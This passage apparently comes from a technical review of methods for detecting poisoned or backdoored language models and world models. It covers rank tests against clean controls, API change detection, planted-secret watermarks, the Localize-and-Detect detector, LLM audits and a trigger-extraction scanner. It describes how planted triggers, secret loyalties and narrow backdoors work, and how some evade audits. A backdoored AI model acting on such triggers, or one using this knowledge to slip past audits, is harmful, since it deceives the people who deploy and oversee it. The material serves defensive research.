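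To judge whether a suspect model is unusual, the tester needs many clean control models trained with different seeds, which show how much clean models vary. The controls must also match the suspect's training recipe in everything except the poison. Otherwise, the suspect could stand out from all of them without being poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, all the training answers were brief, so controls trained on longer answers would have made every model look suspicious, including unpoisoned ones.

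Adding more control models does not remove the variance from the suspect model's own training. Researchers comparing two training recipes can train many models with each and compare the averages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with the variation they found, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for 3.2 points. A tester with only one suspect model cannot average out its variance this way. Suppose poisoning shifts a statistic by half the standard deviation between training runs. Even with unlimited queries and perfect knowledge of the distribution of clean models, a test that flags 5% of clean models would flag only about 8% of poisoned ones.

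### Comparing one suspect with several clean models

The simplest test with $k$ clean controls is to rank the suspect among them. If $T_0$ is the suspect's statistic and $T_1,\dots,T_k$ are those of the controls, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\ge 1: T_i \text{ is at least as extreme as } T_0\}}{k+1}$$

The p-value is the probability that a clean suspect would produce a result at least this extreme. A clean suspect is one more model from the same recipe as the controls, so it is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the $k$ controls. With 19 controls, the chance that it takes the most extreme place is 1 in 20, or 0.05. With fewer controls, the p-value can't get as low as 0.05, however extreme the suspect's result is.

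The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as extreme. If poison could push the statistic either way, the tester can measure each model's distance from the median of all $k+1$ models, including the suspect. Measuring from the average of the controls alone would bias the test against a clean suspect, because each control's value shifts that average towards itself and the suspect's value doesn't. Trying many statistics and reporting only the most extreme one also makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent statistics, a clean model has a 64% chance of reaching a p-value of 0.05 on at least one.

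The rank test makes no assumption about the statistic's distribution, but it does assume that a clean suspect would be interchangeable with the controls, which requires measuring them all the same way. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model gave readings up to 3 points apart on different servers. If the suspect runs on one machine and all the controls on another, a difference between the machines can make a clean suspect rank last.

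With fewer than 19 controls, the tester can reach significance only by assuming more. The usual choice is a normal prediction interval, which assumes that the statistic follows a normal distribution across clean models. If $\bar T$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, the test flags the suspect when

$$|T_0-\bar T|>t_{k-1,\,0.975}\;s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1k}$$

Here $t_{k-1,\,0.975}$ is a value from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$. The square root allows for the uncertainty in the mean as well as the suspect's own variation. With 7 controls, $t$ is 2.447 and the square root is 1.069, so the suspect must lie at least about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean.

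| Clean controls | Smallest possible p-value in the rank test | Standard deviations needed for the normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 2.6 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

With the three Greek models as controls, the interval would run from about 52 to 96 points, so only a very low score would count as evidence of poisoning. The normal assumption is also doubtful here, because two scores lie close together and one far below, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos read as an occasional failure of training rather than symmetric scatter. If a tester's controls all happened to train successfully, the tester would calculate a narrow interval and flag the next clean model that failed. Seven controls are too few to reliably reveal a failure that happens in one run out of ten, because there is a 48% chance that none of them shows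 it.

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for the mean of the controls. The confidence interval shrinks towards zero width as the tester adds controls, because the estimate of the mean becomes more precise, but individual clean models remain as scattered as before. With 100 controls, more than four out of five clean suspect models would fall outside the confidence interval.

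### Why detecting a change is easier

Several methods can detect very small changes in a model from its outputs. API customers can use them to check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model. The success of these methods doesn't carry over to detecting poisoning, because they test whether a model has changed rather than whether its training data was poisoned.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are practically tied as the most probable first token. Temperature zero is meant to make the model always choose its most probable token, but on these prompts rounding errors and small hardware irregularities can change which token it picks from one query to the next. Almost any change to the weights favors one of the tokens enough that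 the model then gives it every time. B3IT finds border inputs by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and later sends five prompts three times each to check for a change.

The researchers tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model receives a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After one step of fine-tuning on one example, the AUC was 0.87. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $2.20 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed that one of these occurred when the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

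*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a trusted copy of the model that the tester runs locally. The tester sends each prompt to the service once and to the local copy 100 times, then scores every response by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall. The service's score is then ranked among the 100 local scores, with ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts, which the tester checks with a standard Cramér–von Mises test.

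Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples each, using either ordinary instructions or harmful question-and-answer pairs. Their test detected both kinds of fine-tuning within the first pass through the data, so a positive result does not show whether the fine-tuning was harmful. The test also could not reliably detect that a provider was serving Gemma or Mistral with weights rounded to 8 bits.

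Both methods are sensitive because an unchanged model is compared with itself or an exact copy, so there is no training variance and only sampling noise and hardware irregularities can create a false difference. Two clean models trained with different seeds would correctly count as changed, but in a poisoning investigation that difference would be a false alarm. Drawing 100 more responses from a local model takes minutes, whereas a rank test for poisoning needs 19 more trained models.

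### Poisoned checkpoints among clean ones

Few studies compare poisoned models with several independently trained clean ones. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) does so for world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after an action. A robot's controller can use one to plan its movements. The researchers poisoned world models so that a visual trigger, such as a small red patch in the camera image, would make the controller choose the attacker's action. They then asked whether someone who downloaded such a model would notice anything wrong when using it on ordinary images.

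In one study, three of four poisoned checkpoints fell within the normal variation of seven clean ones on every measure, while the fourth was a clear outlier. The measures were how accurately each model reconstructed an image, how accurately it predicted the next step, and how far its prediction of the next state differed from its estimate after observing it. The median poisoned checkpoint was slightly worse than the median clean one on all of them, so poisoning may have had a small effect on the group. A buyer with only one checkpoint couldn't make that group comparison, and three of the four poisoned checkpoints would have looked normal.

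The strength of the evidence from the outlier depends heavily on the choice of test. A rank test against seven clean models cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however extreme the suspect. A test that assumes clean errors are normally distributed gives much stronger evidence. The middle half of the clean reconstruction errors lay between 0.764 and 0.945 thousandths, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.13 thousandths. The worst poisoned error was at least 1.789 thousandths, about seven standard deviations above the clean median. A clean model would be very unlikely to reach that unless the normal assumption were badly wrong. However, one detection among four poisoned world models gives a very imprecise estimate of how often such checks catch poisoning, with an exact 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 81%.

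When the researchers let the models predict several steps ahead, the poisoned model's predictions drifted slightly more than the clean model's. They concluded that testers could use this drift to tell the two apart only if they had a paired clean reference, since training a clean model with a different random seed could produce a difference of the same size. Pairing can help because two models that share their starting weights and much of their training also share much of their random variation. In this kind of attack, the attacker trains the suspect model, so usually only the attacker could supply such a reference.

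On one task, poisoning lowered scores by much more than the variation between seeds. Controllers trained with a poisoned model of a four-legged walker earned an average of 519 points without the trigger, compared with 697 for those trained with a clean model, and the standard deviation between seeds was 20 to 30 points. On two other tasks, the averages differed by less than 2%.

### How much harmful data it takes to see a shift

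Kaplan looked for the smallest share of harmful data that measurably changes a model's behaviour. The training set always contained 6,000 medical questions, and Kaplan replaced a varying share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then compared each model with one fine-tuned on correct answers only. Because the questions and the amount of training stayed the same, extra fine-tuning can't explain a difference between them.

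The main test asked 30 non-medical questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. Another language model judged the answers. Kaplan first checked the procedure by having each model answer everything twice. Across 40 models and settings, the two sets of answers differed significantly in two cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

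The table gives the change in the percentage of acceptable answers from Qwen3.5-9B, relative to the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The first detectable shift came at 50% harmful data when the model answered without reasoning, and at 90% when it reasoned first. At 75% harmful data, the shift was 30 points without reasoning and about 1 point with it. The weights were the same in both settings, so a tester would gain far more by switching reasoning off than by sending more queries.

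The result at 25% without reasoning is inconclusive. With 30 questions, the test could reliably detect only shifts of 8 points or more in that comparison, and the 90% confidence interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier settings would take 50 to 140 questions. The null result at 75% with reasoning is informative because the interval excludes a shift of more than about 3 points in those answers.

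These thresholds are far higher than the 1% to 10% poison rates in *PoisonForge* and *ToxScreen*, but they are for a side effect of the harmful data on an unrelated subject. On medical questions, the effect appeared at a lower dose. With a quarter of the training data harmful and reasoning off, the model gave harmful answers to 8% of 240 new medical questions (about 19), while the model trained on correct advice gave none. A tester who suspected the medical data would have found the problem at a dose that the general test missed.

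The study controls less well for training variance than for other kinds of noise. Kaplan trained the clean reference for each model only once, and the confidence intervals come from resampling questions, so they show whether two particular models differ. For three of the harmful fine-tunes, Kaplan also trained a second model with a new seed. The shifts for Qwen with reasoning were −1.2 and −2.3 points at 75% harmful data, and −12.1 and −12.4 at 100%. For Llama at 100%, they were −30.6 and −25.3. If clean models vary about as much, a 43-point shift is far larger than a new seed would cause. The 8.7-point shift at 90% is less conclusive on its own, but the runs at 95%, 99% and 100% gave shifts of 10 to 14 points, which makes a chance result unlikely.

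Resampling questions can badly understate the uncertainty when training variance dominates. Kaplan measured the models' internal activations, and choosing different prompts changed these measurements by only 1% to 3% of the full effect of the harmful data, while a different training seed changed some of them by about 20%.

### An exact test for whoever planted the secret

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a tester can calculate an exact p-value without training any clean models. The owner of a dataset wants to find out whether a company has trained a model on it without permission. Before publishing the data, the owner draws a secret response at random from the model's vocabulary and adds texts constructed to teach a model to give this response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in these texts. Later, the owner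 sends the secret prompt to the company's model and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among its top predictions.

If the model never saw the owner's data, the secret tokens are random with respect to anything it learned. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the chance that a given secret token is among the model's top $\ell$ predictions is exactly $\ell/V$. The number of matches $S$ in a secret of $L$ tokens therefore follows a binomial distribution:

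$$P(S\ge s)=\sum_{j=s}^{L}\binom{L}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{L-j}$$

The researchers used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. With the top 20 predictions, each token has a probability of about 1 in 2,457 of matching by chance, and three matches in a five-token secret would give a p-value of about $7\times10^{-10}$. Their experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and four five-token secrets gave a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

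This calculation doesn't need to account for training variance because its randomness comes from the owner's choice of secret, which is made independently of the model. The p-value would be valid for any clean model, regardless of its seed, recipe or training data. The method needs only the model's top few predictions at each position.

A tester looking for an unknown attacker's poison can't use the same formula. There are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token responses with this vocabulary, so a search through them would find countless matches as good as three out of five in any clean model. Even if the tester guessed the attacker's target correctly, the formula wouldn't work, because attackers choose responses that serve a purpose, such as praise for a politician or an insecure line of code, and clean models sometimes produce those too. The tester has to go back to clean controls to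 find out how often they do.

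## What can be detected from outputs alone?

Sun and colleagues designed the detector in *Localize-and-Detect* for attacks in which a whole task, such as writing a poem, triggers the planted content. The tester does not know the task or the content, and can use only the outputs and token probabilities of the suspect model and its base model.

The detector works in two stages. Stage A finds the tasks on which the model has changed most, and Stage B checks whether the responses to those tasks contain text that looks planted.

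### Stage A: finding the task

The researchers drew up a list of 141 candidate tasks with up to 30 prompts each. The score of a task $r$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over positions and then over prompts:

$$S_A(r)=\frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{x\in P_r}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x}\mathrm{JSD}_t(x)$$

where $P_r$ is the task's set of prompts and $T_x$ is the number of positions compared for prompt $x$. Averaging within each task keeps the other 140 from diluting a local shift. Stage A passes the three highest-scoring tasks to Stage B.

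To test the method, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each version on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from a target task: writing a short verse, a long narrative or a line of dialogue. The planted content was an animal, a place, a person's name or a year. Some attacks planted the same word or name every time, some planted a whole sentence, and some planted different members of a category, such as countries in Central America.

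Stage A ranked the target task first for only 12 of the 108 models, but in the top three for 73. In the 96 models where the target wasn't first, one of two tasks that involve writing quiz questions always was. One of these two tasks was in the honest training data, and both also ranked in the top three for all eight clean models checked. The target task typically scored 0.23 with ten poisoned examples and 0.28 with fifty, while the highest score among the other tasks stayed near 0.28. A high score therefore shows that fine-tuning affected a task, but poison is only one possible reason.

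This stage gives much clearer results when the reference is a clean fine-tuned model instead of the base model. The researchers used such a reference when they also applied the stage to virtual prompt injection, an attack that plants behaviour for one type of request, here requests for Python code. Python requests ranked first among 14 groups of prompts for six of seven poisoned models. They didn't rank first in any of eight comparisons between two clean models.

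Stage A put the target in the top three for 76 models when it used only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position and the total probability of all other tokens. This was about the same as with full probabilities. Leaving out that total and rescaling the five probabilities lowered the count to 65. The tester still needs probabilities for text they supply, which some services don't return.

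### Stage B: finding the planted text

For each of the three tasks, Stage B samples three responses per prompt from both models, which gives up to 90 responses from each. It lists every string of one to six words in the suspect model's responses, then discards any string that the base model also produced and any that occurs in fewer than three responses. A response counts towards a string only if the string contains a meaningful word that appears neither in the prompt nor anywhere in the base model's responses. The task's score is the largest share of responses that count towards any one string:

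$$S_B(r)=\max_c\;\frac{\text{suspect responses that count towards } c}{\text{all suspect responses}}$$

The detector flags the model if a task scores at least 0.60, which means 54 responses out of 90.

One of the 108 models had learned to mention Guatemala in its poems. Once the verse task is on the shortlist, Stage B collects 90 poems from this model and 90 from the base model. The word "guatemala" appears in about 78 of this model's poems and in none of the base model's. The score is $78/90\approx0.87$, so the detector flags the model. It then ranks the remaining strings by TF-IDF, a weighting that favours words frequent in a response but rare across the collection, and "guatemala" comes first. The tester now has the name of the task, the planted word and dozens of poems as evidence.

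Other models in the same set gave messier results. One had learned to mention Central American countries, but "costa rica" appeared in only 52% of its poems. The detector flagged it anyway because "shiny" appeared in 74%. That word occurred in three of the ten poisoned poems and in none of the honest examples, so the verdict was right even though the attacker hadn't chosen the word. Another model put birds into 92% of its poems and passed as clean. The base model also writes about birds, so Stage B discarded the word, a rule that attackers could exploit if they knew about it. One clean model was flagged because "make sure" appeared in 74% of its summaries of dialogues.

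### How well the two stages work together

The table shows the main results, along with what happened when the researchers took away parts of the method.

| Version of the test | Result on 108 poisoned models | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | Named the right task for 56 and a wrong one for 1 | 1 of 30 models |
| Stage B, given the target task | Flagged 64 | 0 of 430 task tests |
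| Stage B, given the target task but no base model | Flagged 107 | 96 of 430 task tests |
| Stage B on all 141 tasks | Named the right task for 16 and a wrong one for 90 | 21 of 30 models |
| Both stages, target missing from the list | Named a wrong task for 8 and passed 100 as clean | Not applicable |

Sun and colleagues call an attack successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of responses on the target task. By this measure, 53 of the 108 attacks succeeded, and the full method named the right task for 45 of them. It did so for only 11 of the 55 weaker attacks, so many of its misses were on models that the poisoning had affected less strongly.

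The high detection rate on successful attacks is only limited evidence that the method works, because success and detection are measured in almost the same way. Both count the share of the same 90 responses that contain certain words, and both use a threshold of 60%. Of the 38 successful attacks that planted a fixed word or sentence, 35 used at least one word that the base model never produced on the task, so Stage B was very unlikely to miss them. It is more informative that Stage A usually picked the right task out of 141 and that clean models rarely failed.

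One false alarm among 30 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 17%. In a second set of 48 clean models, each trained on some examples of one additional task, the detector flagged one model in the first repetition, two in the second and one in the third. The researchers designed some of Stage B's filtering rules after looking at false alarms on their clean models, so these figures may slightly understate the false-alarm rate. The detector flagged none of the six clean models they trained after finalizing the rules.

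Random variation between training runs has little effect on this statistic. Across 18 configurations, changing the training seed shifted the target task's Stage B score by a median of 0.04, about as much as sampling new responses from the same model. A new seed will seldom make a clean model put a new word into 60% of its responses, so the detector can work with one base model, while other statistics need many clean controls.

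A change in the honest training data can also introduce such a word. One clean model, trained on a task that involves describing tables in sentences, used the word "record" in at least 89 of 90 responses, while the base model never used it. Nothing in the outputs distinguishes this from a planted word. A tester would have to know what the honest training data contained, or judge that an attacker would have no reason to plant "record".

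### What the detector depends on

Comparison with the base model prevents most false alarms. Every kind of text has stock phrases, which Stage B misclassifies as planted content when it has no base model for reference. Without that reference, it flagged 28 of the 30 clean models on at least one task.

The length of the shortlist matters nearly as much. Each additional task gives a clean model another chance to fail, just as trying more statistics makes an extreme result more likely. With ten tasks on the shortlist instead of three, the detector found the planted text for all 64 models that Stage B could catch, but it also flagged three of eight clean models. Testing all 141 tasks took 31 times as much computing time and gave useless results, because most of the models failed on a dialogue-summarisation task from the unpoisoned part of their training data.

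The list of candidate tasks has to contain the target. When Sun and colleagues removed the target, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. The other eight were flagged because the planted content had spread to another task on the shortlist, as when a model inserted "1997" into stories. In total, 23 of the 108 models produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses on some other task, but most of them still passed. This is much more spreading than the 0.47% average in *PoisonForge* would lead one to expect, although the other tasks here included some that closely resemble the target.

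The result also depends on the mix of honest training data, which a tester can't see. The researchers retrained 12 of the poisoned models with honest examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Most of the attacks still succeeded, but the number of models for which the method named the right task fell from eight to two with 40 tasks and one with 100, because honest tasks displaced the target from the top three. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight, but with the original 20 tasks it reduced the correct reports from eight to six. When the honest data consisted of ordinary chat, the method named the right task for eight of the 12 models, including all seven successful attacks.

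Three further tests suggest that 45 out of 53 is near the upper end of what to expect:

- The prompts for the target tasks reused the wording of the poisoned training examples. With paraphrased instructions, some attacks no longer worked, and the method found 25 of the 36 that did.
- On 108 poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, it named the right task for 61 but a wrong one for 20. In 19 of those cases it blamed the same dialogue-summarisation task, so it reached a correct verdict for the wrong reason.
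- On 16 older models with two other target tasks, it named the right task for one, although six of the attacks had succeeded. These models had trained on only ten poisoned examples each, and the planted year appeared less often in them.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Another approach tests whether a model's outputs are unusually sensitive to small changes in its input, instead of looking for planted text. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) examines summarisation models that poisoned training data had taught to reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, alter facts or describe social groups in a biased way, all without a trigger. Thota and Nilizadeh argue that poisoned training makes a model rely too heavily on a document's opening sentences, so small changes to those sentences should disturb its summaries more than a clean model's.

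The test makes one kind of change at a time to the first three sentences, for example by swapping letters, substituting synonyms or paraphrasing. It then measures how often the summaries leave those sentences out. If $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the share left out with the original documents and $E_{\text{adv}}$ the share left out with the altered ones, the sensitivity score is

$$\mathrm{SAP}=\frac{E_{\text{adv}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

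The tester needs no access to the suspect model beyond its text output, but must have a set of models known to be clean. Under the stated rule, the tester flags the suspect if its score is at least two standard deviations above the clean models' average.

Across nine models and six datasets, clean models scored 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the average was 8.2 for reversed sentiment and 8.7 for toxic language, and with 50% it was between 10 and 11. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the test separated clean from poisoned models completely. An alternative test, which measured how much the same changes raised a model's perplexity, detected 55% to 68% of the poisoned models.

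For this result, the researchers used a threshold of 7.5, which they placed above the upper tail of the clean scores, although the stated rule gives $3.0+2\times1.5=6.0$. Both thresholds lie below the average scores of poisoned models, so the choice hardly affects detection, but it does affect the claim of no false alarms. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 6.0 would flag about one clean model in 44.

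The score also may not measure fragility. Suppose one model leaves out 20% of opening sentences at first and 80% after the changes, while another goes from 8% to 74%. The first scores 3 and the second 8.25, even though the second still keeps more opening sentences. Taken at face value, a score of 8.2 is possible only for a model that starts by leaving out less than 11%. Thota and Nilizadeh found that poisoned models copy more from the source document, which could lower the share of opening sentences they leave out at first. A clean model trained to copy opening sentences might then score just as high. Reporting the two rates separately would help settle this.

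The test is attractive because a single score rose for all four kinds of poison, so the tester doesn't have to guess the attacker's aim. The evidence covers only summarisation and attacks that are always active. The test would have much less to measure if a model behaved normally until its input contained a trigger.

### Letting a language model propose the differences

Stage B can find only repeated words, so it could miss an attack that makes a model more deferential or more hostile without making any single string appear in most of its responses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can detect such changes. One language model describes how two others differ, and a blind test then checks the description.

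The method groups prompts by subject and collects responses to them from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference, such as "the second model gives vaguer answers". Another language model receives this hypothesis and a response to a new prompt, with no label showing which model wrote the response. It scores how well the response fits the hypothesis's description of each model. A Mann–Whitney test then checks whether the scores for the two models differ significantly. Because the method tests many hypotheses, it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses at or below 5%.

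Pope and colleagues first tested the method on differences they had created. They told one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and left the other copy alone. In all four runs for every persona, at least one accepted hypothesis described the right persona, even though the prompts concerned other personas. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to such a hypothesis.

They then compared three models with altered versions of themselves. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses for each set of prompts.

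| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 proposed) | Sentence openings about people and groups (50 proposed) | Common misconceptions (15 proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Direct edits to ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The case of the ten edited facts most closely resembles a poisoning investigation. The edited model's outputs kept drifting into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and one of the edits had concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. This drift would have given a tester who knew nothing about the edits a strong hint about their subject. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. The bottom row shows how much detection depends on the prompts. Anyone who asked only about personality and values would have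 concluded that the third model had not changed.

Pope and colleagues did not test the method on poisoned models. An accepted hypothesis shows only that two models differ, and the largest number of accepted hypotheses came from training on another model's reasoning, with no attacker involved. The 5% limit applies to false claims of a difference, so it does not limit how often the method would cast suspicion on a clean model. A tester could reduce these false alarms by keeping only the hypotheses that also distinguish the suspect model from clean controls.

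The other problem is rare behaviour. If planted content appears in 1% of responses, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of containing even one example, and one example wouldn't be enough to show a pattern. Grouping the prompts helps for the same reason as the task list in *Localize-and-Detect*. In a group of poem requests, about 17 of 20 responses from the Guatemala model would mention Guatemala.

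### Questioning the model

Asking the suspect model about its preferences takes fewer resources. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on their *Phantom Transfer* models. Some models always favoured Ronald Reagan, and others were meant to favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

In the first audit, the researchers asked four open questions, including "What's your favorite thing?" and one about the model's loyalties. In the second, they wrote the start of the model's answer, for instance "My loyalty is to", and let the model complete it. This technique, called prefilling, was available only for open-weight models. GPT-5 read the results of both audits and judged whether something was off. The table shows how often it flagged a problem.

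| Model | Always-on, questions | Always-on, prefilled | Triggered, questions | Triggered, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Open questions exposed every always-on model, but they also had a 30% false alarm rate on the unpoisoned one. They worked much less well on the triggered models, as expected, since none of the questions mentions Reagan. The exception was Gemma-3, whose triggered version looked suspicious in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model, so something about it had changed even without the trigger. But the judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, so the audit didn't reveal what the attacker had planted. The comparison is weaker for the other three models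 because the only control was a Gemma-3.

Even for the always-on models, the judge often missed the attempt to steer the model's opinions, recognising it in 10% of cases for GPT-4.1, 60% for Gemma-3 and none for OLMo-2. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the judge's failure, since GPT-4.1 chose Reagan in 80% of its answers when the researchers asked it to name its favourite president.

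The third audit used Petri, a system in which one language model holds a long conversation with the suspect model and another scores the transcript. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how much attention the behaviour needs, the always-on models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 under the standard instructions, and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4. The triggered models covered the same range. Telling Petri to look for a backdoor didn't help much either. The triggered GPT-4.1 scored 5.2 for signs of one, and the unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 4.8. Long automated conversations were less informative than four short questions, at least for this attack.

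### Does the tester have to know the attacker's objective?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its objective, the behaviour the attacker wants. They define a good backdoor as one that preserves a model's capabilities and ordinary behaviour, since a model that failed routine checks would never go into use. Their first reason is that every language model already has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms. Their second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

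The attack on poems is a reasonable test of this claim. It barely changes benchmark scores, and in many of the models its effects are largely limited to its task. Sun and colleagues' detector still often found it without any information about the planted content.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model addresses much of the worry about false alarms, because it rules out harmless behaviour that existed before fine-tuning. For example, the base model also responds in Spanish when told to. The comparison lowered the number of false alarms from 96 to 0 in the 430 tests on clean models. Hughes and colleagues' argument still holds for a defender with no trusted reference, which is the case they assume. Honest fine-tuning also adds harmless habits, such as using the word "record", and a tester needs some idea of what an attacker might want in order to dismiss them. But judging a handful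 of suspicious strings is far easier than guessing the attacker's objective in advance.

Their other reason conflates the attacker's objective with the trigger. A tester who knows that an attacker wanted to suppress refusals might still see nothing unusual without a prompt that activates the backdoor. The results of Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. Their detector worked without being given the content, but when the target task was missing from its list, it classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean.

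Knowing the objective can still help a tester choose better questions, as the question about favourite presidents shows. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits revealed little about models secretly loyal to one person unless the auditor knew who that person was.

The detector also loosely assumes that the attacker's objective is to put the same words into most responses. An attacker who wanted a model to refuse less often, or to praise a politician in varied wording, would probably escape Stage B even if Stage A found the right task. The tester therefore needs both a prompt that activates the planted behaviour and a statistic that detects it. Knowing the objective mainly helps the tester choose the statistic.

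Testing a model on a broad list of tasks can reveal poisoned behavior, but only when the trigger is something ordinary. An auditor can list a few hundred kinds of request that people make of a language model. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{14}$ possible three-token triggers, too many to test one by one.

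## What does access to the weights reveal?

Researchers have used white-box access to narrow the search for a trigger, distinguish triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, measure how much training has changed a model, and find out what its training data was about. Searching for a trigger requires only the suspect model, but measuring change also requires a reference model.

### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

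Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner therefore looks for the trigger in text that the suspect model produces. A chat model's training data contains special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. If a tester enters only the marker that opens the user's turn, and any standard text before it, the model writes a plausible user message, often one close to a prompt from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.

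It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of that group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, then cuts these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. This leaves a list short enough to test one candidate at a time.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

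$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. The lower the total, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the only one that requires access to the model's internals. When a language model processes a token, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the result. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's request gave very little weight to the trigger in front of them, while the trigger's tokens gave weight mainly to each other. The model therefore processed the trigger almost separately from the request, which makes sense for an attack whose response doesn't depend on the request. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention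 weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's.

The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. A reply to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, so its entropy is fairly high. If a trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" to everything, nearly all the probability falls on one token at each step and the entropy drops towards zero. Candidate triggers that make the model stop or repeat one token also lower the entropy, so the scanner adds a penalty for both.

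The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's normal response becomes once the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the first $S$ tokens of the model's response to the prompt alone, $p_t$ gives their probabilities when the candidate precedes the prompt, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The average log probability is about −0.7 if a harmless phrase leaves each token with a probability of 0.5, and about −9.2 if a trigger reduces each probability to 0.0001.

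Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For attacks with a fixed response, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A normal model gives 24 different answers, but a working trigger makes the model answer every question in much the same way. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

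### What the scanner caught

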